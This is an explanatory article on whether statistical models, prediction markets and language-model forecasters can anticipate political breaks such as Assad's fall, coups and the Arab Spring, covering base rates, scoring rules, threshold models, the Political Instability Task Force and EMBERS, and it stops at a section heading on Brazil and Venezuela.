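# Can AI forecasting systems anticipate uprisings, upset elections and other political breaks?

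## Rare events, structural breaks and how forecasts are scored

Political forecasting is the attempt to say in advance, usually as a probability, whether a government will fall, a war will start or a candidate will win. Statisticians build models from economic and political data, and traders bet in prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. In the last few years, researchers have also begun putting these questions to large language models. Much of political forecasting is easier than it sounds, because most countries change little from one month to the next. Discontinuities, or breaks, are harder to forecast. These are political events that depart sharply from the recent course of affairs, such as revolts, coups and upset elections.

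Syria went through a political break at the end of 2024. *Armed opposition forces overthrow al-Assad and form interim government* (International IDEA, 2024) dates the start of the rebel offensive to 27 November. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December, ending his family's 54-year rule.

Polymarket, a prediction market, ran a contract on whether Assad would stay president through 31 December 2024. According to the tracking site Struct, 3,493 traders put about $10 million through it. The prices here come from *Betting on Assad's Fall*, a newsletter piece by Wolinsky, an investor who had publicly recommended the bet. Before Aleppo fell, a contract paying a dollar if Assad lost power cost 3.5 cents. It cost 4.8 cents on 29 November, when rebels held most of Aleppo, and 34 cents a day later. On 7 December, while Damascus was falling, it still cost about 70 cents. The forecasting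 site Metaculus, where no money was at stake, opened the question *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024) on 5 December and closed it the next day. The 29 people who answered together gave Assad a 70% chance of lasting out the year, two days before he fell.

The 3.5% forecast was not necessarily a failure, though it looks like one, and it is easier to defend than the 4.8 cents. Events with a true chance of 3.5% happen about one time in thirty. The contract also had only about five weeks left. If a risk of 3.5% every five weeks held steady, it would compound to roughly 31% over a year, so the forecast did not imply that the dynasty was secure.

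### Rare event, structural break, surprise

A rare event can occur in a stable process. Suppose a country has a 3% chance of a coup every year, and nothing in its army, economy or constitution changes that number. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one coup is about 60%. However disruptive the coup is when it happens, the 3% figure will have been correct throughout.

A structural break is a change in the process that produces events, after which past frequencies no longer give the right odds. The idea comes from economics, where Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, treat such breaks as the main cause of badly wrong forecasts. The damaging kind is a location shift, in which the long-run average of a series moves from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0^*$. Until forecasters update the old average, their errors will average $\theta_0^* - \theta_0$ and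 so lean in one direction. If only the model's other parameters change, the errors grow but have no systematic direction.

A location shift in politics can be very hard to see. Suppose the yearly chance of a coup in one country rises from 2% to 6%. A forecaster who still says 2% is too low by a factor of three, but there is a 54% chance that ten years will pass without a coup, and so without any visible sign of the mistake. Across fifty such countries, the same shift raises the expected number of coups from one a year to three, which people will notice fairly soon.

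A structural break seems to have happened in Africa. Brian Kagoro and Bob Wekesa, in Wits University's *Extra-constitutional changes of government in Africa* (2026), write that army takeovers, which many people had assumed were over, "have come back in a big way". Since 2020 soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and twice in Burkina Faso, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). So many coups could in principle occur by chance in a stable process, but there is independent evidence that political processes change. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, re-tested a leading statistical model of political instability and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the years its makers had used to validate it, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. They concluded that the drivers of instability "are not constant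 over time".

Whether an event is a surprise depends on what the observer expected. On the day Assad fled, Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote in *How the world got Syria wrong* (2024) that the collapse "came as a surprise to everyone", and noted that governments had treated Syria as a "frozen conflict" for years. Three days earlier, in *Why Assad's regime is collapsing so quickly* (2024), Lister had written that the rebels' gains "should not entirely be a surprise". According to the Washington Examiner's *Warning signs were there that Assad's grip in Syria was faltering*, a senior American official declined to use the word "surprised" and called the regime "very brittle", since Russia and Iran could no longer help it as they used to. Officials have their own reasons to avoid admitting surprise, but if this one was right, the structural break in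 Syria came before 27 November, as other conflicts wore down Assad's backers, and the offensive revealed that the odds of collapse had already risen. Whether 3.5% was too low depends on how much of that a careful trader could have seen.

Coups come closest to being rare events with a knowable rate because there have been hundreds of them, though the run of coups in Africa shows that the rate can change. Revolts are harder to classify. A successful revolt may itself change the odds of the next one by showing everybody that the government can fall, and the country's long record of quiet then becomes less useful as a guide. An upset election here means one won by a side that the pre-election consensus gave less than a 25% chance. Such a result is always a surprise, but it often doesn't signal any deeper change, since sides with a 20% chance should win one time in five. It is evidence of a structural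 break only when the polls or voting habits behind the consensus have stopped working as they did. A discontinuity and a structural break can therefore each occur without the other. For example, a country's coup risk can shift to 6% a year and ten years can still pass without a coup.

### Base rates and warning signs

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. There have been about four coup attempts per hundred country-years since 1950, so 4% is a reasonable first guess for the chance of an attempt next year in a country the forecaster knows nothing else about. The set of comparable cases is called the reference class, and the estimate depends a good deal on which cases the forecaster includes.

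The base rate also depends on how the event is defined. Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a widely used list of coups, count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the executive. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 are conspiracies and only 472 are successful coups. A forecaster who uses the full list to estimate the base rate of successful coups will overestimate it by a factor of about two and a half.

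Choosing a reference class by region raises the same problem. On 8 September 2025 large demonstrations began in Kathmandu after Nepal's government banned social-media platforms, 26 of them according to International IDEA's *Prime minister resigns amid violent crackdown on protesters* (2025). The prime minister resigned the next day, and the crackdown left at least 73 people dead. This was the third South Asian government in three years to collapse amid mass protests (Staniland, 2025). Before it happened, a forecaster could have used South Asia over those three years as the reference class. That would have given two collapses in about 24 country-years, or 8% a year, far above what most of the world's history would suggest. Although that choice looks good in hindsight, a forecaster who picks the class because two governments there have just fallen is already assuming that something has changed,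 so the base rate is not independent evidence of a change.

Nepal's uprising was an onset, the start of unrest where there had been none. The tenth month of a civil war is a continuation, so a status quo forecast, which assumes things will stay as they are, gets it right without any insight. Conflict researchers call a possible onset in a country with no recent conflict a hard case, because forecasters have no recent violence to use as a clue.

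A forecaster should move off the base rate when a warning sign appears. The size of the move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears before an event than when no event follows. The forecaster multiplies the odds of the event, the chance for divided by the chance against, by this ratio. A 4% base rate is odds of 1 to 24. If arrests of senior officers are five times as common before coups as otherwise, a wave of arrests raises the odds to 5 to 24, or a probability of about 17%.

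The same calculation in reverse shows why the Syrian price on 29 November was strange. Going from 3.5 to 4.8 cents multiplies the odds by only 1.4, which would make sense if regimes about to fall were only 1.4 times as likely to lose a major city in two days as regimes about to survive. The next day's jump to 34 cents multiplied the odds by ten. Traders may have been slow to react, or there may have been too few of them. By Wolinsky's account, trading became easier only as the price rose, so a handful of small orders may have set the early prices.

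Forecasters can be good at two separate things, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that one in ten of the countries given a 10% chance of a coup has one. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, such as 15% to a country that then has a coup and 1% to a neighbour that doesn't. A forecaster who gives every country a 4% chance every year is perfectly calibrated as long as the coup rate stays at 4%, but those forecasts can't help a foreign ministry decide which embassy to evacuate.

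### Scoring a probability

Write $p$ for the forecast probability of an event and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of a single forecast is

$$(p - y)^2$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, with lower better. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

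Again lower is better. Both are in daily use. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, scores by Brier and Metaculus by the logarithm, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note. Here is what three forecasts earn:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
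| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If an event happens, the Brier score rates forecasts of 1% and 10% as similarly poor, while the log score penalizes the 1% forecast twice as heavily as the 10% one. For a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score is still just under 1, but the log score is over 9. A forecast of zero receives an infinite log penalty.

The Brier and log scores can disagree about which forecaster is better. If five of a hundred countries have a revolt, a forecaster who gave every country a 1% chance narrowly beats one who gave every country 10% on average Brier score, 0.049 to 0.050, where lower is better. On average log score, also lower is better, the 10% forecaster wins, 0.215 to 0.240. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that such scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a score also means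 deciding which mistakes matter.

What the scores share is that both are proper: a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating an honest belief. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for having the wrong odds, and it is zero only when $p = q$.

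When Assad fell, a forecast of 3.5% earned a Brier score of 0.93, and the Metaculus group's 30% for his departure earned 0.49. The expected penalty for wrong odds in the 3.5% forecast was zero if the true chance before Aleppo fell was 3.5%, and 0.07 if it was 30%. The realised score is 0.93 either way, so Assad's fall alone cannot show that the traders who paid 3.5 cents had the odds wrong. A hundred unrelated contracts at the same price could, because three or four should pay out, and ten payouts would be very hard to attribute to luck.

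The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is also the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time. That would score 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

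Always forecasting the base rate earns a Brier score of 0.25 on political questions where half the events happen, but 0.029 where 3% do. An average score of 0.05 is therefore very good on close elections but worse than repeating the base rate on coups. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, accordingly compares the models' scores with the base rate for each group of questions. Even so, a forecaster can miss nearly every break and still have a good average score if most cases are quiet.

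### Machines, people and the pull of the base rate

By late 2026, the best language-model forecasters, systems that search for information and return a probability, are statistically level with top human forecasters on general question sets. The humans in these comparisons are often superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in tournaments. Parity across all questions does not show how well either group forecasts political breaks, or which does better.

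The other thing to find out is whether leaning on base rates, which is sound practice on nearly every question, hides the breaks. An example from *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows how that might look. GPT-4o, by now an old model, had to say yes or no to an escalation of conflict in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It answered no every time and missed all five escalations, the one in Israel in October 2023 among them. A simple statistical model that did not even have the countries' names caught all five. Its F1 score, a measure that combines misses with false alarms, was 0.370, which works out at 17 false alarms. GPT-4o was therefore right 115 times and the simple model 103 times, and anybody counting correct answers would have preferred the system that never gave a warning. (Llama, Meta's model, had the opposite habit in countries with little news coverage, where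 it answered yes every time.)

GPT-4o's 120 "no" answers don't show that it was unable to detect the risk of escalation. Five of the 120 cases escalated, a base rate of about 4%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who put every case at 4% would also have said no 120 times if forced to answer yes or no. A forecaster who put Israel at 30% that October would have given the same answers, because 30% is still below even odds.

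## Country-risk models and why the timing of revolts escapes them

Revolts usually surprise the people living through them as well as outside forecasters. Four months after the Berlin Wall came down, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling firm, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% had expected one but not so quickly, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. People tend to overestimate in hindsight how well they foresaw an event, so the share who had expected it was probably even smaller.

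The economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification. In East Germany it meant joining the official parades, voting for the only list and keeping quiet at work. When almost everyone does this, a hated government looks secure even to its opponents, because each of them knows only a few people's real opinions.

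### Hidden discontent and thresholds

Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it. Each weighs this discomfort against the danger of speaking out, which might mean losing a job or going to prison. The danger shrinks as the number of open opponents grows, because the police can't arrest everyone. When the crowd is large enough that a person's discomfort outweighs the danger, that person joins in.

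In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already called that tipping point a person's threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined a hundred people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single participant, because nobody else would join after just one person.

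In symbols, write $N(r)$ for the number of people whose threshold is $r$ or less. If $r$ people are rioting now, $N(r)$ will be rioting a moment later, and the crowd stops growing at the first $r$ for which

$$N(r) = r.$$

In the original square, $N(r) = r + 1$ up to $r = 99$, so there is always one more person to join until all 100 are in revolt. In the altered square, $N(1) = 1$, so the revolt stops with the first person. The average threshold is 49.50 in the original and 49.51 in the altered version, so no opinion poll could tell the two crowds apart.

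Kuran applied the same threshold model to revolutions, with two additions. Outsiders can't observe the thresholds, because people hide the opinions behind them. Thresholds also change as prices rise or a government starts to look weaker. In one of Kuran's examples, ten people have thresholds, measured as the share of the population in open opposition, of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. One person, or 10%, is in open opposition. The next person needs 20%, so no one else joins. Then something annoys that person, whose threshold drops to 10%. Opposition rises to 20%, which brings in a third person, and so on until 90% of the society is in revolt. If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, the same annoyance would have produced two dissidents and no revolution.

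A forecaster who knows how angry a society is, but not each person's threshold for joining a riot, can estimate the risk of an uprising but may still be unable to predict one. Suppose that each of a hundred people in a fairly calm city joins once a certain number of others are rioting, and that this threshold is drawn at random from 0 to 99 for each person. The chance that all of them end up rioting is $101^{99}/100^{100}$, about 2.7%. In an angrier city, where thresholds are drawn from 0 to 79, the chance is nearly 40%. The forecaster can say with confidence that the angrier city is about fifteen times as likely to erupt, but should still answer "probably not" when asked whether it will.

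### The Political Instability Task Force

Country-risk models are meant to distinguish countries prone to unrest from calm ones. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) explains how it works. The researchers wanted to predict which stable countries would be unstable in two years.

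Goldstone and colleagues first listed every onset of instability between 1955 and 2003. They counted civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, genocides and mass political killings, and "adverse regime changes". Most of these regime changes were sharp slides towards autocracy, of six points or more within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy, but the category also included state collapses and radical revolutions such as Iran's in 1979. Merging events that overlapped or followed each other within five years left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9% a year for onsets.

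The list leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy, meaning those with fewer than 1,000 deaths. It includes only Romania's among the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, so the model treats East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia as stable that year. This greatly limits the model's use to anyone who wants warning of revolts.

Because onsets are so rare, the team borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar people who don't. They matched each onset with three countries drawn at random from those in the same region that were stable around that time. If instability began in a sub-Saharan country in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with the condition that year of three other sub-Saharan countries that were free of instability from 1965 to 1971. Without this matching, a model could score well just by learning that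 Africa had more civil wars than Western Europe. Some onsets had no usable data from two years earlier, so the team compared 117 onsets with 351 controls. They drew the controls three times to check that the results didn't depend on the draw.

They then tested many possible causes in a logistic regression, a standard method that weights each condition and adds the weights into a risk score. They kept four variables, and the table gives the effect of each on the odds of an onset two years later. Other variables, including income inequality, inflation, oil exports and ethnic diversity, added nothing once those four were in the model.

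| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Fewer than four | 22.0 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
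| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

The top four rows are categories of a single variable, regime type. Factionalism here means winner-take-all politics between hostile blocs, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand before its 2006 coup. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 13.5 to 101 for factional partial democracies and 3.4 to 142 for violent neighbours. Still, half-open political systems look dangerous, while a dictatorship that permits no competition looks about as safe as a full democracy such as Denmark, other things being equal.

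To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, the team chose the cut-off at which the model made errors equally often on onsets and controls. It correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls. A model using the variables from an earlier, very influential civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin correctly classified about 71% of each on nearly the same cases. The team also tried neural networks, expecting a more flexible method to find patterns the regression had missed, but saw no substantial improvement.

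### What 80% accuracy means when onsets are rare

Those accuracy figures come from a sample in which one case in four is an onset, but the true rate is about 1.9% of country-years. At that rate, 19 of every 1,000 country-years lead to an onset. A model this accurate flags 15 of those 19, but it also flags 18.2% of the other 981. That is 179 false alarms, or about twelve for every correct warning. A flag is 4.4 times as common before an onset as otherwise, so it raises the probability of an onset from 1.9% to just under 8%.

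Goldstone and colleagues ran a test that was closer to real forecasting, with much the same result. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it for the next ten years, ranking all eligible countries each year on two-year-old data and re-estimating the weights as new years came in. An analyst who flagged the top fifth of each ranking would have caught 18 of the 21 onsets between 1995 and 2004, but would also have flagged 233 country-years in which no onset followed. That is about 25 flagged countries a year, of which roughly two had an onset.

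Countries on the list had an onset 7.2% of the time, 24 times the 0.3% rate for countries off it. Counting correct answers would again favour a forecaster who never gives a warning, because an analyst who wrote "stable" beside every country would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model.

The usual scores barely reflect the difference. If the analyst had given 7.2% to every country on the list and 0.3% to every other, the best possible numbers in hindsight, the average Brier score would have improved from 0.0166, the score for giving every country the base rate, to 0.0158. The log score would have improved more, from 0.086 to 0.068.

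Results from the matched samples are easy to misread. In those samples, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of risk went on to have an onset. In the 1995–2004 test, the top tenth contained 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or 11%. The share fell because stable countries made up far more of the cases, as they do in reality, not because the model had become worse at telling countries apart.

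The test was also slightly easier than it looks. It simulated an analyst working in 1994, but the researchers had chosen the model's four variables after seeing data up to 2003, so only the weights were set strictly without later data. Four of the 21 onsets were not in the data when the team chose the model: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model put three of them in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases can't establish much.

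The model's accuracy rose slightly when the team used data from one year before each onset instead of two, and fell only to 75% when they used data from four years before. They present this as a sign of robustness, and it is, but it is also a sign that the model detects a lasting condition and little that changes as the crisis approaches. Regimes seldom change type from one year to the next and infant mortality changes slowly, so a country that is on the list this year will probably be on it next year. By the team's estimate, almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth of risk have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. An embassy can use these estimates to plan its staffing for the decade, but not to predict the year of an onset.

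### The Arab Spring

On 17 December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in Tunisia, set himself on fire after a dispute with local officials. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled the country four weeks later. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011, and the revolts in Libya, Syria and Yemen grew into long civil wars. The World Bank's Elena Ianchovichina wrote, in a passage Democracy Digest reproduces, that most Arab states "had been thought to be more stable than other developing countries". The CIA had no analyst dedicated to Tunisia, where nothing of note had happened for years.

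The task force's published weights lead to a similar view of the region. Full autocracy is the safest category in the model, and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Assad's Syria fit it because neither allowed a real contest for the top office or tolerated opposition. Tunisia and Egypt did hold elections of a sort, and if that made them partial autocracies, their odds of instability would have been about six times those of a full autocracy. Little else in the model would have raised their estimated risk. Infant mortality in both was well below the world average by 2010. Tunisia has two land neighbours and Egypt only three, not counting Gaza, so neither could meet the condition of armed conflict in four neighbouring states. News that a president had fled from a crowd did spread across their borders in 2011, but the model has no variable for that.

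Even a perfect version of this model might have rated Tunisia safe. The Tunisian revolution killed a few hundred people and led to free elections, so it probably didn't count as an onset of instability under the task force's rules. Egypt's 2011 uprising may not have counted for the same reasons, although the 2013 coup would. It is fairer to criticize the model over Libya and Syria, which descended into the kind of war it was meant to predict.

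One structural forecast, published by the demographer Richard Cincotta in March 2008, did single out North Africa. His model used only the age structure of a country's population to estimate its chances of becoming a liberal democracy. According to *Life Begins After 25* (2012), his retrospective for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, the 2008 article named Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt as a cluster likely to make the shift. Governments fell in three of the five within four years, but only Tunisia came close to liberal democracy, until President Kais Saied suspended its parliament in 2021. The article's other cluster was Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela, and Venezuela later became much less democratic. The model seems to have identified a region where the existing order had become hard to sustain, but it did not predict the year that order would end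 or whether it would end in revolt, reform or war.

### Models built for unarmed revolts

A model trained on civil wars and democratic collapses may be the wrong tool for predicting an uprising like Tunisia's. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, tried to build one suited to nonviolent uprisings. They took four families of theory about why people rise up and chose a short list of measurable variables for each. In grievance theories, people rebel when life gets bad enough. In modernization theory, uprisings stem from economic development and the demands that come with it, while in resource mobilization theory they depend on whether the discontented have the means to organise. In political opportunity theories, people rise up when openings in the political system give challengers a better chance of success.

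Chenoweth and Ulfelder judged each list by how well it forecast cases outside the data used to fit it. One of their measures was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year with an uprising than to a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The political opportunity variables did best, and the highest AUC in the study was about 0.75. If risk scores are bell-shaped, that corresponds roughly to flagging two-thirds of the country-years with an uprising and a third of those without one, so a flag only doubles the odds of an uprising.

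Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four lists to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that structural conditions explain these uprisings less well than the choices of the people involved. That is a reasonable reading, but the forecasts would also be weak if structural causes mattered a lot and the researchers had measured the wrong ones, or measured the right ones badly.

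A group of political scientists later trained eight kinds of machine-learning algorithm, and five combinations of them, on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on the years that followed. The data included structural measures such as population, income and religious divisions, together with yearly counts of political events in the news. The best AUC was 0.83 for unarmed conflict, a clear improvement on 0.75, and 0.98 for armed conflict.

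The figure for armed conflict is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers were forecasting whether a conflict would be under way in a given year, so correctly forecasting the tenth year of a civil war counted as a success just as the first did. The most influential predictor of armed conflict was a country's human-rights score, which is generally terrible in places already at war. Unarmed conflict was harder to forecast with all thirteen algorithms they tried. If crude methods were the problem, some of these algorithms should have closed more of the gap, so the models more likely lack information. Kuran's theory suggests what kind, since none of the inputs measures what people would say if they felt safe.

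The same researchers looked at what one of their strongest models would have forecast for the Arab world in 2011. It gave Egypt about an even chance of an unarmed uprising and Morocco a slightly higher one, which are remarkably high probabilities for such a rare event, and both countries had uprisings. But it gave Jordan and Bahrain almost no chance, and they had major uprisings too. Syria's probability of an unarmed conflict was close to zero, and its probability of civil war was about 1%. None of the region's other countries got a high probability of an unarmed uprising. The researchers kept those years out of the training data, but they knew what had happened in 2011 when they built the model, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in 2010 would have been.

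*Factors of Nonviolent Revolutions' Onset*, a 2025 machine-learning study in the Russian Sociological Review, covers a much longer period than earlier studies of this kind. It starts from the observation that unarmed uprisings are a rapidly growing share of all revolutions. If so, the armed insurgencies of the 1960s and 1970s, which supply many of the cases in older models, are becoming a worse guide to what the next revolt will look like.

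### Unpredictable in principle, or only so far

Kuran argues that revolutions go unforeseen because of how they happen. Nobody can observe other people's thresholds for joining a protest, and many people don't know their own because they have never faced a line of police. Tiny differences in those thresholds can determine whether one person protests or a million do. A trustworthy warning would also tend to prevent the revolt it predicted, because a ruler who learned that crowds would come out in March could arrest the organisers or raise wages in February.

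People who build these models usually reply that they never promised dates. They distinguish the slow conditions that make a country vulnerable, such as its type of regime, from the political build-up of strikes and protests, and from triggers such as Bouazizi's death. People in despair have set themselves on fire in other countries and other years without bringing down a government, and no model is likely to predict which such act will set off a revolt. On this view, a trigger only works where the pressure is already high, and a model can measure that pressure.

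Both sides can be right about the two imaginary cities, because the forecaster could rank them correctly and still have no way of knowing whether the angry one would erupt. The disagreement is about how much of the risk a country's visible features reveal. If governments that look alike on paper face very different amounts of hidden anger, the rankings will be poor. The task force's 24-fold difference between listed and unlisted countries is good evidence that visible features reveal quite a lot about the risk of civil wars and democratic collapses. An AUC of 0.75 to 0.83 suggests that they reveal considerably less about unarmed revolts, the kind Kuran set out to explain.

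Crowds may also be less fragile than Granovetter's example implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to individuals' behaviour in the threshold model and found that this can make the group's behaviour more predictable. In the altered square, for example, one person is rioting and 99 are waiting, because nobody has a threshold of 1. Suppose each of the 99 has a 1% chance every minute of joining on a whim, and nobody who joins goes home. There is a 63% chance that at least one will join on a whim in the first minute, and a 95% chance within three minutes. One is enough, because two rioters bring in the people with a threshold of 2 and everyone else follows. The riot that one person's caution seemed to have prevented is now almost certain, and a forecaster could predict it without knowing who that person was.

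This helps the modellers more than it helps Kuran, but only up to a point. If the whims come once a year instead of once a minute, the forecaster knows that the square will probably erupt but still can't say when. An onset risk of 11% a year, the rate in the task force's top tenth, means an average wait of about nine years even if the estimate is right. To show skill at timing, a model would have to give the same country a higher probability in the year it erupts than in the quiet years before. Most of the accuracy in the task force's results comes from telling one country from another rather than from timing.

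The modellers' reply also depends on the ranking staying valid, and the evidence for that is less favourable. Bowlsby and colleagues, who found that the task force's model had predicted best in the years used to validate it, checked whether the later decline was due only to the Arab uprisings, a cluster of revolts in autocracies that the model rates as safe. The uprisings did not fully explain it. They found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's work on nonviolent uprisings and in a separate model of armed conflict. Onsets had also become less frequent, with the task force counting 35 in the decade from 1965 and only 17 from 1995 to 2003, but a general fall makes every probability too high without changing the order of countries. For the order to go wrong, different kinds of country must have become the vulnerable ones. A ranking can therefore become outdated without any sign of it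 in the model, and forecasters will find out only when onsets occur in countries it ranked as low risk.

Thresholds become visible once people start acting on them. In Leipzig, where East Germans gathered on Monday evenings in the autumn of 1989, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October, about 120,000 a week later and well over 200,000 the week after that. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) describes how people watching infer a cause's chances of success partly from how many others have joined. A forecaster who also counted the marchers would have learned more about East Germany in those three weeks than from a decade of its infant mortality figures. The country-risk models could not use these counts because they used only one reading per country per year.

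## Models that read news and count political events

Newspapers and social media carry information that yearly country-risk models lack, such as how many people marched last Monday and who is calling for another march on Friday. To use this information in a statistical model, researchers have to turn the text into numbers. The crudest way is to count words, such as the number of posts a day that mention a strike. In event coding, a person or a program reads each news report and stores it as a record of who did what to whom, where and when. Researchers can then add up the protests, arrests or clashes in a country each week. Many forecasting projects get such counts from GDELT and ICEWS, two large machine-coded collections.

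Researchers then fit a model to past cases to learn how the counts usually changed before unrest. They feed in new counts every day or month to get a new probability, so the estimate for a single country can jump within weeks.

### EMBERS in Latin America

Most published tests of such models use events that the researchers already knew about. EMBERS, a system funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, is an exception. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that it ran day and night from November 2012 and emailed about 40 warnings a day. The paper evaluates those about protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, its reason and a probability. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research company, compiled their own list of protests from newspapers and scored the warnings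 against it every month.

The warnings came from five models. The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook for announcements of protests, such as the phrase "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets shared fewer than 20 times. The volume model counted 614 words and 192 phrases about unrest and combined them with exchange rates, GDELT and ICEWS counts, and the number of people using Tor, software that hides its users' identity. A Twitter model started with a few words such as "protest" and "march" and kept adding terms that appeared alongside them. In 2014 it found Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a topic that a fixed list of keywords would not have included. The cascades model measured how a topic spread from one Twitter user to the next. The baseline model used no news and forecast the kinds of protest that had been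 common in the past three months.

Another program merged these warnings and removed duplicates. When a model named an unlikely combination of city, cause and group, the program could replace the city with the nearby one where such protests had been most common. This corrects many errors, but it would also move a warning of a quiet town's first protest to a city where protests were common.

A warning could count as a hit only if a protest occurred in the same country within seven days of the forecast date. It then earned up to one point each for date, place, type of protest and group. Suppose a warning had the right city and grievance, but its date was two days off, it wrongly forecast a peaceful protest, and it listed students instead of truckers as the protesters. It would get 0.71 for the date, 1 for the place, 0.67 for the type and 0 for the group, a total of 2.38 out of 4.

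The scoring was lenient. The ten countries together had hundreds of protests a month, and the scoring software paired them with warnings in whatever way gave the highest total quality. Some warnings must have been matched with unrelated protests. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a warning sent after a march had begun could still count as early.

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with IARPA's targets. Recall is the share of protests that matched a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that matched a protest.

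| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Probability score | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

These are good numbers, though the probability score in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so a forecaster who gave every warning in month 36 a probability of 87%, the hit rate in hindsight, would have scored about 0.89. The separate probabilities therefore added little to the average score, even though Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that warnings with higher probabilities matched protests more often.

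Much of the forecasts' quality also came from predicting protests that recur. Ramakrishnan and colleagues break down one month's scores by model. The baseline model averaged 3.0 out of 4, and none of the models that read the news did better. They also compared the whole system, EMBERS, with a simple forecast that repeated the protest rate of the past three months. The two were about equally good in an ordinary month such as November 2013, but EMBERS scored nearly half a point higher in months of major uprisings, when the recent rate was a poor guide.

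### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

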